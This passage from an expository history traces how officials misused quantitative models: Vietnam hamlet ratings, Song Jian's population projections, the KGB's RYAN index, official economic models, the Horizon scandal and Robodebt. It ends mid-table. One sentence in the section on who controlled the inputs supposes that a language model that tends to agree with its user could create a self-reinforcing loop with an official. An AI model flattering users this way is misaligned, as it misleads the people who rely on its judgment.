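The study found little sign that advisers shaded their answers to please anyone. Of the 40 advisers, only one said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings, and only two reported pressure from a district chief, which they had resisted. People do not readily admit such things, and the researchers acknowledged that advisers might be leaving some declines unreported. In eight districts the adviser's rating differed from the researchers' by more than a grade, and in seven of those the adviser's was higher. Six of those seven advisers spoke no Vietnamese, and none of the seven had a civilian colleague in the district. Ignorance explains the higher ratings at least as well as dishonesty does, because an adviser who cannot talk to villagers has to rely on officials, who tend to describe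 their own work favourably.

The advisers also overrated large hamlets most often, by more than a grade in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for small ones. A national figure based on population gives these errors extra weight. Even an accurate figure would have left out a great deal, including the threat from the North's regular army. That army conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and a hamlet's militia and school could not stop it.

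### Song Jian's population projections

In China the doubtful numbers came from the modellers themselves. Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union who specialised in cybernetics, turned to population between 1978 and 1980. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done the most to trace his influence. Her *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, although Americans usually saw it as the product of a repressive communist state. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song boldly and arbitrarily modified the work of the Club of Rome, an international group that had used a computer model to warn of limits to growth.

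Greenhalgh told the American radio programme Marketplace (2010) that Song's formulas for population were the same as those for missiles, with only the inputs changed. She also said that China had no reliable population data at the time. His calculations therefore gave exact-looking results from unreliable data.

A population projection starts with the number of people of each age. For each following year, the program subtracts the expected deaths, makes everyone else a year older, and adds the births. It calculates births by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age. A control engineer can treat the birth rate like the steering of a missile, adjusting it until the projected population reaches the target.

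Small changes in the birth rate have large effects over a century, because the number of births in one generation determines the number of mothers in the next. At about 2.1 children per woman, a generation replaces itself. With *f* children per woman, each generation has *f*/2.1 times as many births as the last, so after *n* generations births are (*f*/2.1)ⁿ times the starting number. The table uses invented figures, not Song's. It starts with 20 million births a year and covers four generations, or roughly a hundred years.

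| Children per woman | Births a year after four generations |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 83 million |
| 2.3 | 29 million |
| 2.1 | 20 million |
| 1.5 | 5 million |
| 1.0 | 1 million |

An error in the fertility figure grows in the same way. If officials believe women have 2.2 children when they actually have 2.3, births a century later will be about a fifth higher than expected. Total population responds more slowly because people already alive stay in the count for decades, but almost all of them die within a century.

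The model also cannot predict fertility, which is a worse problem. The modeller chooses a fertility level, holds it constant for a century, and calculates the consequences. The arithmetic in the top row of the table is correct, but it assumes that family size will not change in a hundred years. Chinese fertility had already been falling for most of the 1970s, under a policy that generally limited couples to two children. An audience that sees only the steepest curve may mistake it for a forecast and conclude that only a limit of one child per couple would be enough.

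Song could reach such an audience because he had a powerful patron. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), which reproduces an article from the magazine *Science*, describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, whose backing helped him rise to an influential post. Greenhalgh argues that Song persuaded the leadership that his solution was scientific. Liang Zhongtang, another Chinese participant, objected in key meetings that rural families would find it unthinkable to have just one child. The leaders could follow this objection without mathematics, but they would have needed another specialist with a computer to check Song's curves. Song won, and in September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter calling on its members to have only one child.

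Song's work probably mattered most in the choice between encouraging small families and forcing nearly every couple to stop at one. This was a very large choice, and Liang's objections show that it was still open. Greenhalgh's *Just One Child*, according to its publisher, shows how a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the making of population policy, but the order of events suggests a smaller role for the model. The government announced in 1979 that it would advocate one child per family, and Song then became a leading campaigner for doing this quickly and with few exceptions. The leadership was thus already moving in his direction, and may have welcomed the projections because they supported a course it favoured.

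China replaced the policy with a two-child limit in 2016, and its population began to fall in 2022. Fertility would probably have kept falling without such a strict rule, so we cannot infer from these events what would have happened if Liang had won.

### The RYAN index

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model in the mid-1970s to compare Soviet and American power. The model, which went into service in 1979, was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Most of the details come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The version released in 2015 has many gaps, and much of it relies on informants whose names the censors removed. The informants it does name include Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain.

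The database held 40,000 weighted elements. The KGB reportedly chose them from the military, political and economic factors that it thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 of its employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The program's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45.

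Whoever sets the weights in an index of this kind largely decides the result. In an invented example, the Soviet Union has 40 per cent of America's economic strength, 90 per cent of its military strength and 30 per cent of its technology. If these count for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the total, the Soviet score is 53, which is below the safe level. If the economy counts for 30 per cent and the military for 50, the score is 63, which is safe, although neither country has changed. And because American power is always set at 100, the Soviet score can fall even if the Soviet Union stays just as strong. A country at 54 drops to 45 if its rival's power grows by a fifth.

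The computer's score was only an estimate of relative strength. The computer did not test the most important assumption, which was that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. The KGB's analysts started from that assumption, so they read a low score as a warning about American intentions.

The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. The KGB had told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model. None of the Politburo's members could have examined 40,000 weights, but the Advisory Board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to men who had almost all trained as engineers. By early 1981, according to a history in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive, the KGB was using the program to conclude that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

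The index's effect on the Politburo's decisions is uncertain. The Advisory Board's report includes a claim, from a source whose identity was redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. But the Board found no sign that the model was connected to any military plan, or that the Politburo had prepared for such a score. It could not tell how much the figures influenced the leaders' thinking.

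### How asking for warnings produced them

RYAN gained a second part in 1981. In May of that year, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made watching for signs of a nuclear attack their first priority abroad. A special unit had to draw up a list of these signs by November. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it, and some officers blamed the short deadline for the list's poor quality.

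The signs came to include blood drives, movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, and activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing new.

None of the political officers who worked on RYAN in London believed an attack was close, and two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still sent whatever they could find, and the Advisory Board describes what followed as a "self-reinforcing cycle" of anxious leaders and alarming reports. When a news story about a local campaign for blood donors matched an item on the list, the station passed it on. In March 1984 headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting. The same month London sent an urgent cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise that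 its officers had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another after listening to the BBC. KGB officers usually left out their exact sources, so Moscow could not tell that it was reading the British news. The CIA (1997) also found that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting this material.

Invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that NATO is preparing an attack. It expects an alarming report from London 99 per cent of the time if NATO is preparing to attack, and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. One such report should raise the probability to 34 per cent, and a second, independent one to 84 per cent. But if officers are so keen to satisfy headquarters that they send alarming reports 95 per cent of the time even when NATO is not preparing to attack, two reports should raise the probability only from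 5 per cent to 5.4 per cent. Moscow's own demands had made the reports almost worthless as evidence, and it did not allow for this.

### The war scare of 1983

The danger, if there was one, was greatest in November 1983. From the 7th to the 11th, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used new procedures and simulated the move from normal readiness to a general alert. Soviet doctrine was that NATO would use an exercise as cover for a surprise attack, and that Soviet forces should strike first if an attack was imminent.

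Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. Air units in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November, the air force stopped all flights except intelligence flights. The alert ended on 11 November.

American analysts at first thought the fear was largely feigned. In a December 1983 study described by the National Security Archive, the CIA held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and did not expect a military confrontation soon. In May and August 1984 the American intelligence agencies jointly stated that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that this had been a serious mistake. It thought Soviet leaders really had feared an attack, and that the United States might have placed relations "on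 a hair trigger" without knowing it.

The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, by a writer working on a book about Able Archer, took the Board's report as conclusive evidence that the scare was real. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015) called the report one of the most worrying about the risk of nuclear war in the Cold War.

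The evidence that the scare nearly led to war is weaker than the evidence that it was real. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation by the Soviet Union and its allies, though the Board doubted that it would have seen every sign. The Board also found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge". According to the CIA's 1997 study, the Kremlin used the scare for political purposes at home, so propaganda and real fear probably existed together. The most likely explanation for the alert is that commanders were unsure what NATO was doing and did not want to be caught unprepared. The alert would still have been dangerous if a false alarm had arrived that week.

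The Board's main complaint was that analysts had picked the likeliest explanation and dropped the others. It wanted them to estimate how probable each explanation was and how much harm would result from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst who saw only a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet fear was genuine should still advise caution if ignoring a genuine fear would be a hundred times as harmful as taking a false one seriously.

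By mid-1984, KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that RYAN was becoming a ritual. Headquarters still asked for reports, but less urgently, and had begun to worry more about an American breakthrough in weapons technology.

### Who controlled the inputs

The American command in Vietnam relied on its own officers to assess its campaign. Song's group chose which fertility levels to project and also argued for the strictest policy. The KGB persuaded the Politburo that the index was needed, then chose the weights, set the danger level and ordered the reports. These arrangements favoured one answer even when nobody falsified anything. The KGB's London officers, for example, mostly sent true stories about British life.

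The arrangement did least harm in Vietnam, partly because an adviser could lower a grade without having to defend a pessimistic report to a superior who had said he believed otherwise. The army also paid outsiders to question villagers the army had not chosen, and they found errors that computing in Saigon could not have revealed. KGB officers could avoid reporting only by missing a deadline, after which Moscow sent a reminder. A language model that tends to agree with its user could create a similar loop with a single official, who would mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion.

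A simple comparison might have helped the KGB, although more computing power would not have. It could have counted the blood drives in Britain in an ordinary year, such as 1975, to learn how many a country holds when it is not preparing for war.

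## Official economic models placed under law, 1945–2025

The economic models that finance ministries and central banks use are too complicated for most ministers to check. But outsiders have been able to study the models' results in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and to run the equations in the latter two, whereas nobody outside the KGB could examine the weights in the RYAN index. Unlike Cybersyn, these models have also survived many changes of government.

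### What a finance ministry's model does

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations that link a country's spending, taxes, prices and output. The British Treasury developed its model in 1970. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which now makes the official forecasts, describes the equations in *The macroeconomic model* (2013). Some are true by definition, such as the one that adds up consumption, investment, government spending and net trade to give gross domestic product (GDP). Others describe how people have behaved in the past. In the equation for household spending, estimated from figures for 1972 to 2002, a 1 per cent rise in real labour income after tax and benefits raises consumption by 0.12 per cent in the first quarter, 0.45 per cent by the fifth and 0.96 per cent in the long run. The rest are working assumptions, for example that employees' pension contributions stay a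 constant share of wages.

To assess a policy, economists run the model twice. The first run, the baseline, assumes that policy stays as it is. The second includes the new measure, and the difference between the two is the estimated effect. Suppose a ministry is considering a tax cut of £10 billion. Next year's output is £1,000 billion in the baseline and £1,004 billion in the second run. The multiplier, which is the change in output for each pound of budget change, is therefore 0.4. If the government collects 40 pence in tax on every extra pound of output, it gets £1.6 billion back, and the cut costs £8.4 billion. Both runs use the same guess about oil prices, so a wrong guess usually distorts the estimated effect less than it distorts either forecast. Chile's CHECO simulator was also meant to assess policies but never got beyond experiments.

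A forecast requires judgement as well as equations. If household spending has been below the equation's prediction for the past year, someone has to judge whether it will stay below. The OBR warns that two forecasters using the same model can reach very different results. The ITEM Club, a private forecasting group, used the Treasury's model and regularly disagreed with the official forecast.

### Public access to the Treasury's model

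The Industry Act 1975, passed under a Labour government, required the British Treasury to keep its economic model on a computer and let the public use it. For a reasonable fee, anyone could make forecasts with the model during office hours, using their own assumptions. The Treasury also had to publish forecasts at least twice a year, with margins of error where possible.

From time to time it also had to analyse the errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been correct. Suppose oil prices unexpectedly double and an inflation forecast proves wrong. If rerunning the forecast with the true oil price gives the right result, the model may be sound. If not, the fault lies in the equations or in the forecasters' adjustments to them.

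According to Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament, the MP Jeremy Bray asked in April 1976 when access to the model would start. The minister Edmund Dell replied that negotiations were under way with several computer bureaux, which would run the model on their own machines. Hansard also records that in November the chancellor, Denis Healey, promised to publish the required forecasts before the end of the year.

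The duty survived the Conservatives' return to power in 1979. Their Industry Act 1980 repealed the next seven sections of the *Industry Act 1975* but kept this one. Parliament ended the duty only in March 2011, when a new law on budget responsibility repealed the schedule that contained it.

By then ministers had given up control of the official forecast. Since June 2010 the Treasury and the OBR have jointly maintained the model under a written agreement, but the OBR's committee makes the main judgements. The OBR can choose which version to use or adopt a different model, so the Treasury cannot dictate the forecast by changing the equations.

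Outsiders could still use the model after the legal duty ended, because the OBR published the complete code in 2013. But the code alone does not reproduce an official forecast. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, runs separate models for individual taxes, and the OBR feeds their results into its own model. In the published code, each of these outside figures stays at its last known value until the user supplies another. An outsider can see how the equations respond to higher wages, but has to look elsewhere to learn why the forecasters expect productivity to improve.

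### The Dutch bureau and its influence

The Dutch government founded its Central Planning Bureau (CPB) in 1945. The bureau makes economic forecasts for the government. Since 1986 it has also calculated the financial effects of rival parties' election programmes, according to DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023). CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* ("charted choices", 2025) is the twelfth edition and covers ten parties.

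The bureau costs the list of measures each party submits, not its published manifesto, so a promise that the party has not turned into a measure does not affect the result. CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028* explains that the baseline is what would happen under unchanged policy. All parties share this baseline, so none can make its plans look cheaper by assuming faster growth than its rivals. The exercise also shows trade-offs that a manifesto can leave vague. DutchNews.nl's *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025) reported that almost all the parties planned healthcare cuts to help pay for extra spending.

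This service has probably helped the bureau survive changes of government. Opposition parties use it before an election and may be in office afterwards, so they have a reason to keep it.

Critics object that the bureau influences elections although nobody elected its economists. Parties that refused to take part in 2023 called its models "neo liberal" and complained that they covered only the financial side of policy. If the model leaves out the benefits of a party's main proposal, the published result shows little except the cost. In *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, Jaspers (2025) complains that politicians treat the results as facts. He describes Frans Timmermans, leader of the Green–Labour alliance, condemning a rival's programme on television because it would push more than 150,000 people into poverty, while his own would lift 170,000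 out. Both figures were model results for 2030.

CPB says in *Charted Choices 2022-2025* that its analysis covers only one aspect of the choice and is not voting advice. CPB (2023) adds that participation is voluntary. The far-right PVV declined in 2023 and then won the election, so a party can do well without a costing. Staying out may still be uncomfortable, since NSC and BBB, which also refused in 2023, took part in 2025. Some smaller parties stay out because they think the exercise is too much trouble, according to NL Times' *More political parties asking to have election plans calculated for feasibility*, so not every absence is a protest.

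The objection is strongest where the model omits something voters care about. But abolishing the costings would not return the bureau's influence to voters, because each party would produce its own figures and the finance minister, with a ministry's staff to help, would have an advantage.

### The Federal Reserve's model and the Lucas critique

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has used its FRB/US model since 1996, under five presidents. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *The FRB/US Model*, announced that the bank was releasing the model's equations, coefficients, data and simulation programs. They said the release was meant to improve public access and understanding, and cited no legal duty, so the bank could presumably withdraw the model as freely as it released it. Luciani (2024), of the Bank of Italy, describes how to run the model in other software in *The U.S.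 Federal Reserve quarterly model in R*. The Federal Reserve updated its public package in May 2026. The Federal Reserve's *FRB/US in EViews* warns that the figures supplied with it are not forecasts by the bank or its staff.

The Federal Reserve also keeps old versions of its model. *Real-Time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (2005) studied 30 of them, using code and data that staff had saved after policy meetings between 1996 and 2003. Such an archive lets researchers reconstruct what the model would have shown policymakers on a given date.

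All models of this type face the Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas. Relations that economists estimate under one policy may no longer hold when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour. Suppose every tax cut in a country has been permanent, and households have spent 80 pence of each pound they received. The government then announces a rebate for one year only. Households save most of it because they know it will end, but a model estimated on the earlier tax cuts predicts that they will spend 80 pence of each pound.

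The British equation for household spending shows signs of this problem. It includes time trends that the OBR describes as an attempt to capture the effects of financial deregulation, among other things. Deregulation was itself a change of policy, and the older relation between income and spending evidently had to be adjusted to account for it.

Economists at the Federal Reserve tried to deal with the problem by modelling people's expectations explicitly. *A Guide to FRB/US* (1996) explains that most of the model's behavioural equations assume that households and firms plan ahead and do the best they can for themselves. Users can also switch between assumptions about how people form expectations, a feature that the US government's data catalogue highlights in its entry for the *FRB/US model*. In the rebate example, a user could run the model once assuming that households extrapolate from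 past tax cuts, and once assuming that they know the rebate will end. If the results differ greatly, the advice depends on a guess about what people believe, and the user still has to choose which guess to use.

### An error that forecasters shared

Many European governments announced large spending cuts and tax rises in 2010 to reduce their deficits. Growth in several of these countries then fell short of forecasts. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Daniel Leigh, a colleague in his department, tested whether forecasters had underestimated how much such measures would reduce output.

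They took the IMF's forecasts of April 2010 for 26 European economies. For each one they recorded how much budget tightening the IMF expected over 2010 and 2011, as a percentage of GDP (strictly, of the economy's potential output), and how far actual growth differed from the forecast. They then estimated this equation:

growth forecast error = α + β × planned tightening

For each additional 1 per cent of GDP in planned tightening, output turned out about 1 per cent lower than forecast (β = −1.095). If forecasters had judged the effects of tightening correctly, β would have been zero, because the size of a country's planned tightening would not have helped to predict the forecast error.

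This suggests that the true multiplier was about 1 higher than forecasters had assumed. Forecasting models do not contain a single multiplier that one can look up, so Blanchard and Leigh had to infer the assumed figure. They thought it was about 0.5, which would make the true figure about 1.5. The table shows what the difference means for a budget cut of 3 per cent of GDP, assuming that each pound of lost output costs the government 40 pence in tax and that debt would have been 100 per cent of GDP without the cut.

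| After a budget cut of 3% of GDP | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Lost tax revenue, % of original GDP | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Reduction in the deficit, % of original GDP | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Debt, % of new GDP | 99.1 | 103.5 |

With the higher multiplier, the cut shrinks the economy enough to cancel half of its effect on the deficit, and debt rises as a share of GDP, at least in the first year. Blanchard and Leigh did not conclude that governments should avoid such cuts, since short-term growth is only one consideration.

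One likely reason for the error is that interest rates were already close to zero. Central banks normally lower rates when a government cuts spending, which limits the fall in output, but by 2010 many could not lower them much further. The IMF's earlier estimates of about 0.5 came from decades when central banks usually could. This is close to the problem Lucas described, since forecasters took a relation estimated under one monetary policy and applied it under another. Blanchard and Leigh found no such error in forecasts made between 1997 and 2008.

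Critics suspected that a few outliers had produced the result. Without Germany and Greece, which had the largest policy changes, the coefficient shrinks to −0.776 but remains statistically significant. *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*, by Pain, Lewis and colleagues, puts more weight on another mistake, forecasters' repeated assumption that the euro crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth was weaker than expected where governments' borrowing costs rose above the assumed level.

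This objection is hard to test, because causation can run both ways. Budget cuts may have reduced growth, and weak growth may then have frightened lenders and raised borrowing costs. If so, adjusting for borrowing costs removes part of the effect that Blanchard and Leigh were trying to measure. They made the adjustment anyway and got −0.839, which suggests that the government debt crisis was not the whole explanation.

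In 2015 Möhlmann and Suyker, writing for the Dutch bureau (CPB), reproduced the study's original estimates. They then used newer growth figures and found an even larger coefficient of −1.311 for 2010–11, but coefficients close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15. There is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated the multiplier in the first years of the crisis, though this does not justify assuming a multiplier of 1.5 at all times.

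Blanchard and Leigh found the same pattern of error as in the IMF's forecasts, with coefficients between −1.1 and −0.4, in those of the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Economist Intelligence Unit. All these forecasters published their work but still made similar errors, probably because they relied on much the same research. Publishing equations had also not prevented another common failing, the lack of a fully developed banking sector, which the OBR acknowledges its model shares with many others. The financial crisis exposed this type of gap.

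Publication made the mistake easier to find. Blanchard and Leigh worked at the IMF, but they could test the other institutions' forecasts only because they had access to them. They also posted nearly all their data and code, which helped economists in The Hague check the result.

### The dismissal of August 2025

Economic models also depend on statistics that other agencies collect. Most of the OBR's equations, for example, use figures from the Office for National Statistics. A leader with no power over a model may still have power over the people who supply its data.

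On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July (Bloomberg News, *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*). It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 (CBS News, *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*). Within hours President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, as the bureau confirmed in a statement (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025). He accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence. The accusation was implausible. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication. The bureau regularly revises them as more employers answer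 its survey.

The law gave McEntarfer very little protection from dismissal. The statute on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, sets a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and that section sets no conditions for removal. The president can also dismiss the director of the Census Bureau, but another statute on govinfo requires him to give his reasons in writing. A similar rule would have required Trump to put his accusation in writing, but not to prove it.

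William Wiatrowski, the deputy commissioner, ran the bureau for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, on 7 August 2026. He took office four days later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026).

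The dismissal does not seem to have changed the figures. Mutikani (2026) of Reuters found no evidence of manipulation and noted that the bureau had continued to report job losses in some months. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, the bureau announced its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. In October 2026 it reported only 29,000 new jobs for September, about a third of what economists had expected (Common Dreams, *US Added Just 29,000 Jobs, Wage Growth Hit New 5-Year Low*).

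Career staff probably did more than the statute to protect the figures. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee, and that career staff would have to approve any change to its data or methods. Trump could remove the head of the bureau by himself, but to falsify its figures he would have needed the help of many people, any of whom might have told the press. That protection could weaken, because the administration wants to reclassify an estimated 50,000 federal employees, which unions say would make them easier to dismiss. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that statisticians will be among them.

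A government can also damage statistics without falsifying them. The economist Heidi Shierholz, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, thinks that lost trust and withheld resources might do more lasting harm than open interference, which whistleblowers would expose. The bureau's funding has fallen by more than 20 per cent in real terms since 2010, according to Mint's *US jobs report* (2026), so the decline began long before the dismissal. At the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were vacant, by one estimate. It had already cut the sample of prices it uses to measure inflation and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025 it could not carry out its household survey, so it could not publish an unemployment rate for October, the first month it had missed in its history.

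## Automated decisions in welfare and prosecution, 1999–2025

From 1999 onwards, public bodies in Britain, Australia, the American state of Michigan and the Netherlands used computer systems that flagged thousands of people for shortfalls, mismatches in reported earnings or high risk scores. Too often, officials treated these flags as proof of debt or dishonesty rather than as a good reason to ask what happened. Unlike economists at other institutions, who could check an official forecast, the people flagged usually lacked the data, training and time to check the result. They included shopkeepers with unexplained gaps in their accounts and former welfare recipients who received letters about debts from five years ago.

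### Horizon's missing money

The Post Office, a British state-owned company, introduced the Horizon accounting system in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered every sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the system showed a shortfall, which the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to cover.

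Faults in the software could produce a shortfall when no money was missing. Suppose a customer pays in £2,000 and Horizon records the deposit twice. The branch has £2,000 from the customer, but Horizon shows £4,000. The subpostmaster counts the cash again and gets the same total. She cannot tell from the screen whether the cause is a software fault, her own mistake or a dishonest assistant.

Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, kept the full log of each branch's transactions, along with its engineers' records of faults. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts from the log, but a subpostmaster could see only the reports available at her branch. In this example, the log would show the same deposit twice. Without it, she could say only that the figure must be wrong. She had none of the five powers of custody, although she had to pay, and her contract gave her no right to see the log.

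The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same case. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*, the Post Office threatened subpostmasters with prosecution to make them cover shortfalls that did not exist.

Counts of the convictions vary. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, or over 50 a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Before Horizon, they had convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year, by Computer Weekly's count. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives more than 700 convictions, probably counting only the cases the Post Office brought itself, since the CPS and other bodies also used Horizon evidence. The Independent's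 *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted.

### The presumption that computers work

English prosecutors once had to meet two conditions under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 to use a document from a computer as evidence. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

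The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office had wanted this change. When the Law Commission consulted prosecutors in 1995, the Post Office's criminal lawyers called the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

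The prosecution still has to prove guilt, and a defendant can rebut the presumption. If she shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. This threshold is low in principle, but she needs some evidence of a fault to meet it, and in the Horizon cases that evidence was in Fujitsu's records. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, gives two examples of how hard it was to show a fault: Seema Misra, whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010, and Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall.

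The same website's author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Green (2024), in *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material*, blames a failure to disclose evidence. The CPS's own guidance tells prosecutors to hand over material that bears on the defendant's explanation, which should have included evidence of faults in Horizon. Instead, Green writes, Post Office lawyers argued in secret hearings that disclosure would not be in the public interest. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government also blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

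The conviction figures cannot settle this dispute, because the rule changed at about the same time as Horizon arrived. It is also unsurprising that nobody quoted the presumption, since lawyers seldom cite a rule that neither side contests. Under the old rule, a dishonest prosecutor could still have told the court that Horizon worked, but would have needed a witness to say so in every case, and a witness who knew about the faults would have risked prosecution for perjury. The presumption removed the need for that witness, and with it an occasion to ask Fujitsu what it knew.

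### Redress and reform

The subpostmasters eventually got the evidence by suing. In a High Court case that ended in December 2019, 555 of them proved that Horizon was not robust and could create shortfalls (Computer Weekly, *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an 'outcome'*). The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them (Computer Weekly, *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*). Few defendants could have sustained such a case alone. An Act of May 2024 then quashed hundreds of convictions at once, so most of the people affected did not have to appeal individually.

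The public inquiry began in 2020 and heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. The inquiry published the first volume of its report, on the human effects and on compensation, in July 2025 (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors. He also found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and that at least 59 had contemplated it, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*. The inquiry has yet to publish its findings on how the prosecutions happened. The legal blogger ObiterJ (2025) explains in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* that it must first give anyone it criticises a chance to respond.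 The police are investigating separately.

By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, and 87 per cent of claims had reached a settlement. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* sets a deadline of 31 July 2027 for claims over convictions and announces an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, some branches used one such program, Capture, from 1992 to 2000, and a 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found that it was probably faulty too. Section 69 was in force for most of that period, so if the investigation finds that Capture led to wrongful convictions, the old rule was not enough protection either.

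Reform of the evidence rules has been slower. The Ministry of Justice consulted on them between January and April 2025. It pointed out that section 69, if Parliament restored it today, might apply to every text message and social media post. The ministry preferred to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's results, and to exclude material that a device merely records. It put breathalyser readouts in the second group, which is questionable because a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor reading.

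In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to restore section 69, but she withdrew it after the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She brought back a redrafted version on 10 March. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said the government had had long enough to consider the matter, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that a possible change to the rules of court procedure would leave the presumption in place.

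PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both the old rule and the presumption out of date for AI. Both rules depend on whether the machine was working properly, but a system that estimates probabilities can work exactly as its designers intended and still be wrong about a particular defendant.

### Robodebt's averaging error

Unlike Horizon, which showed false shortfalls because its software was faulty, the software in Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated correctly but used a wrong method. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income people had reported with tax office records.

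Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax records generally gave totals for longer periods. If someone could not explain a difference between the two, the department divided the total evenly across the fortnights. This was accurate for people with steady earnings. But people who claim benefits for part of a year have often just lost or found a job, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it covered.

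Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$150 in a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
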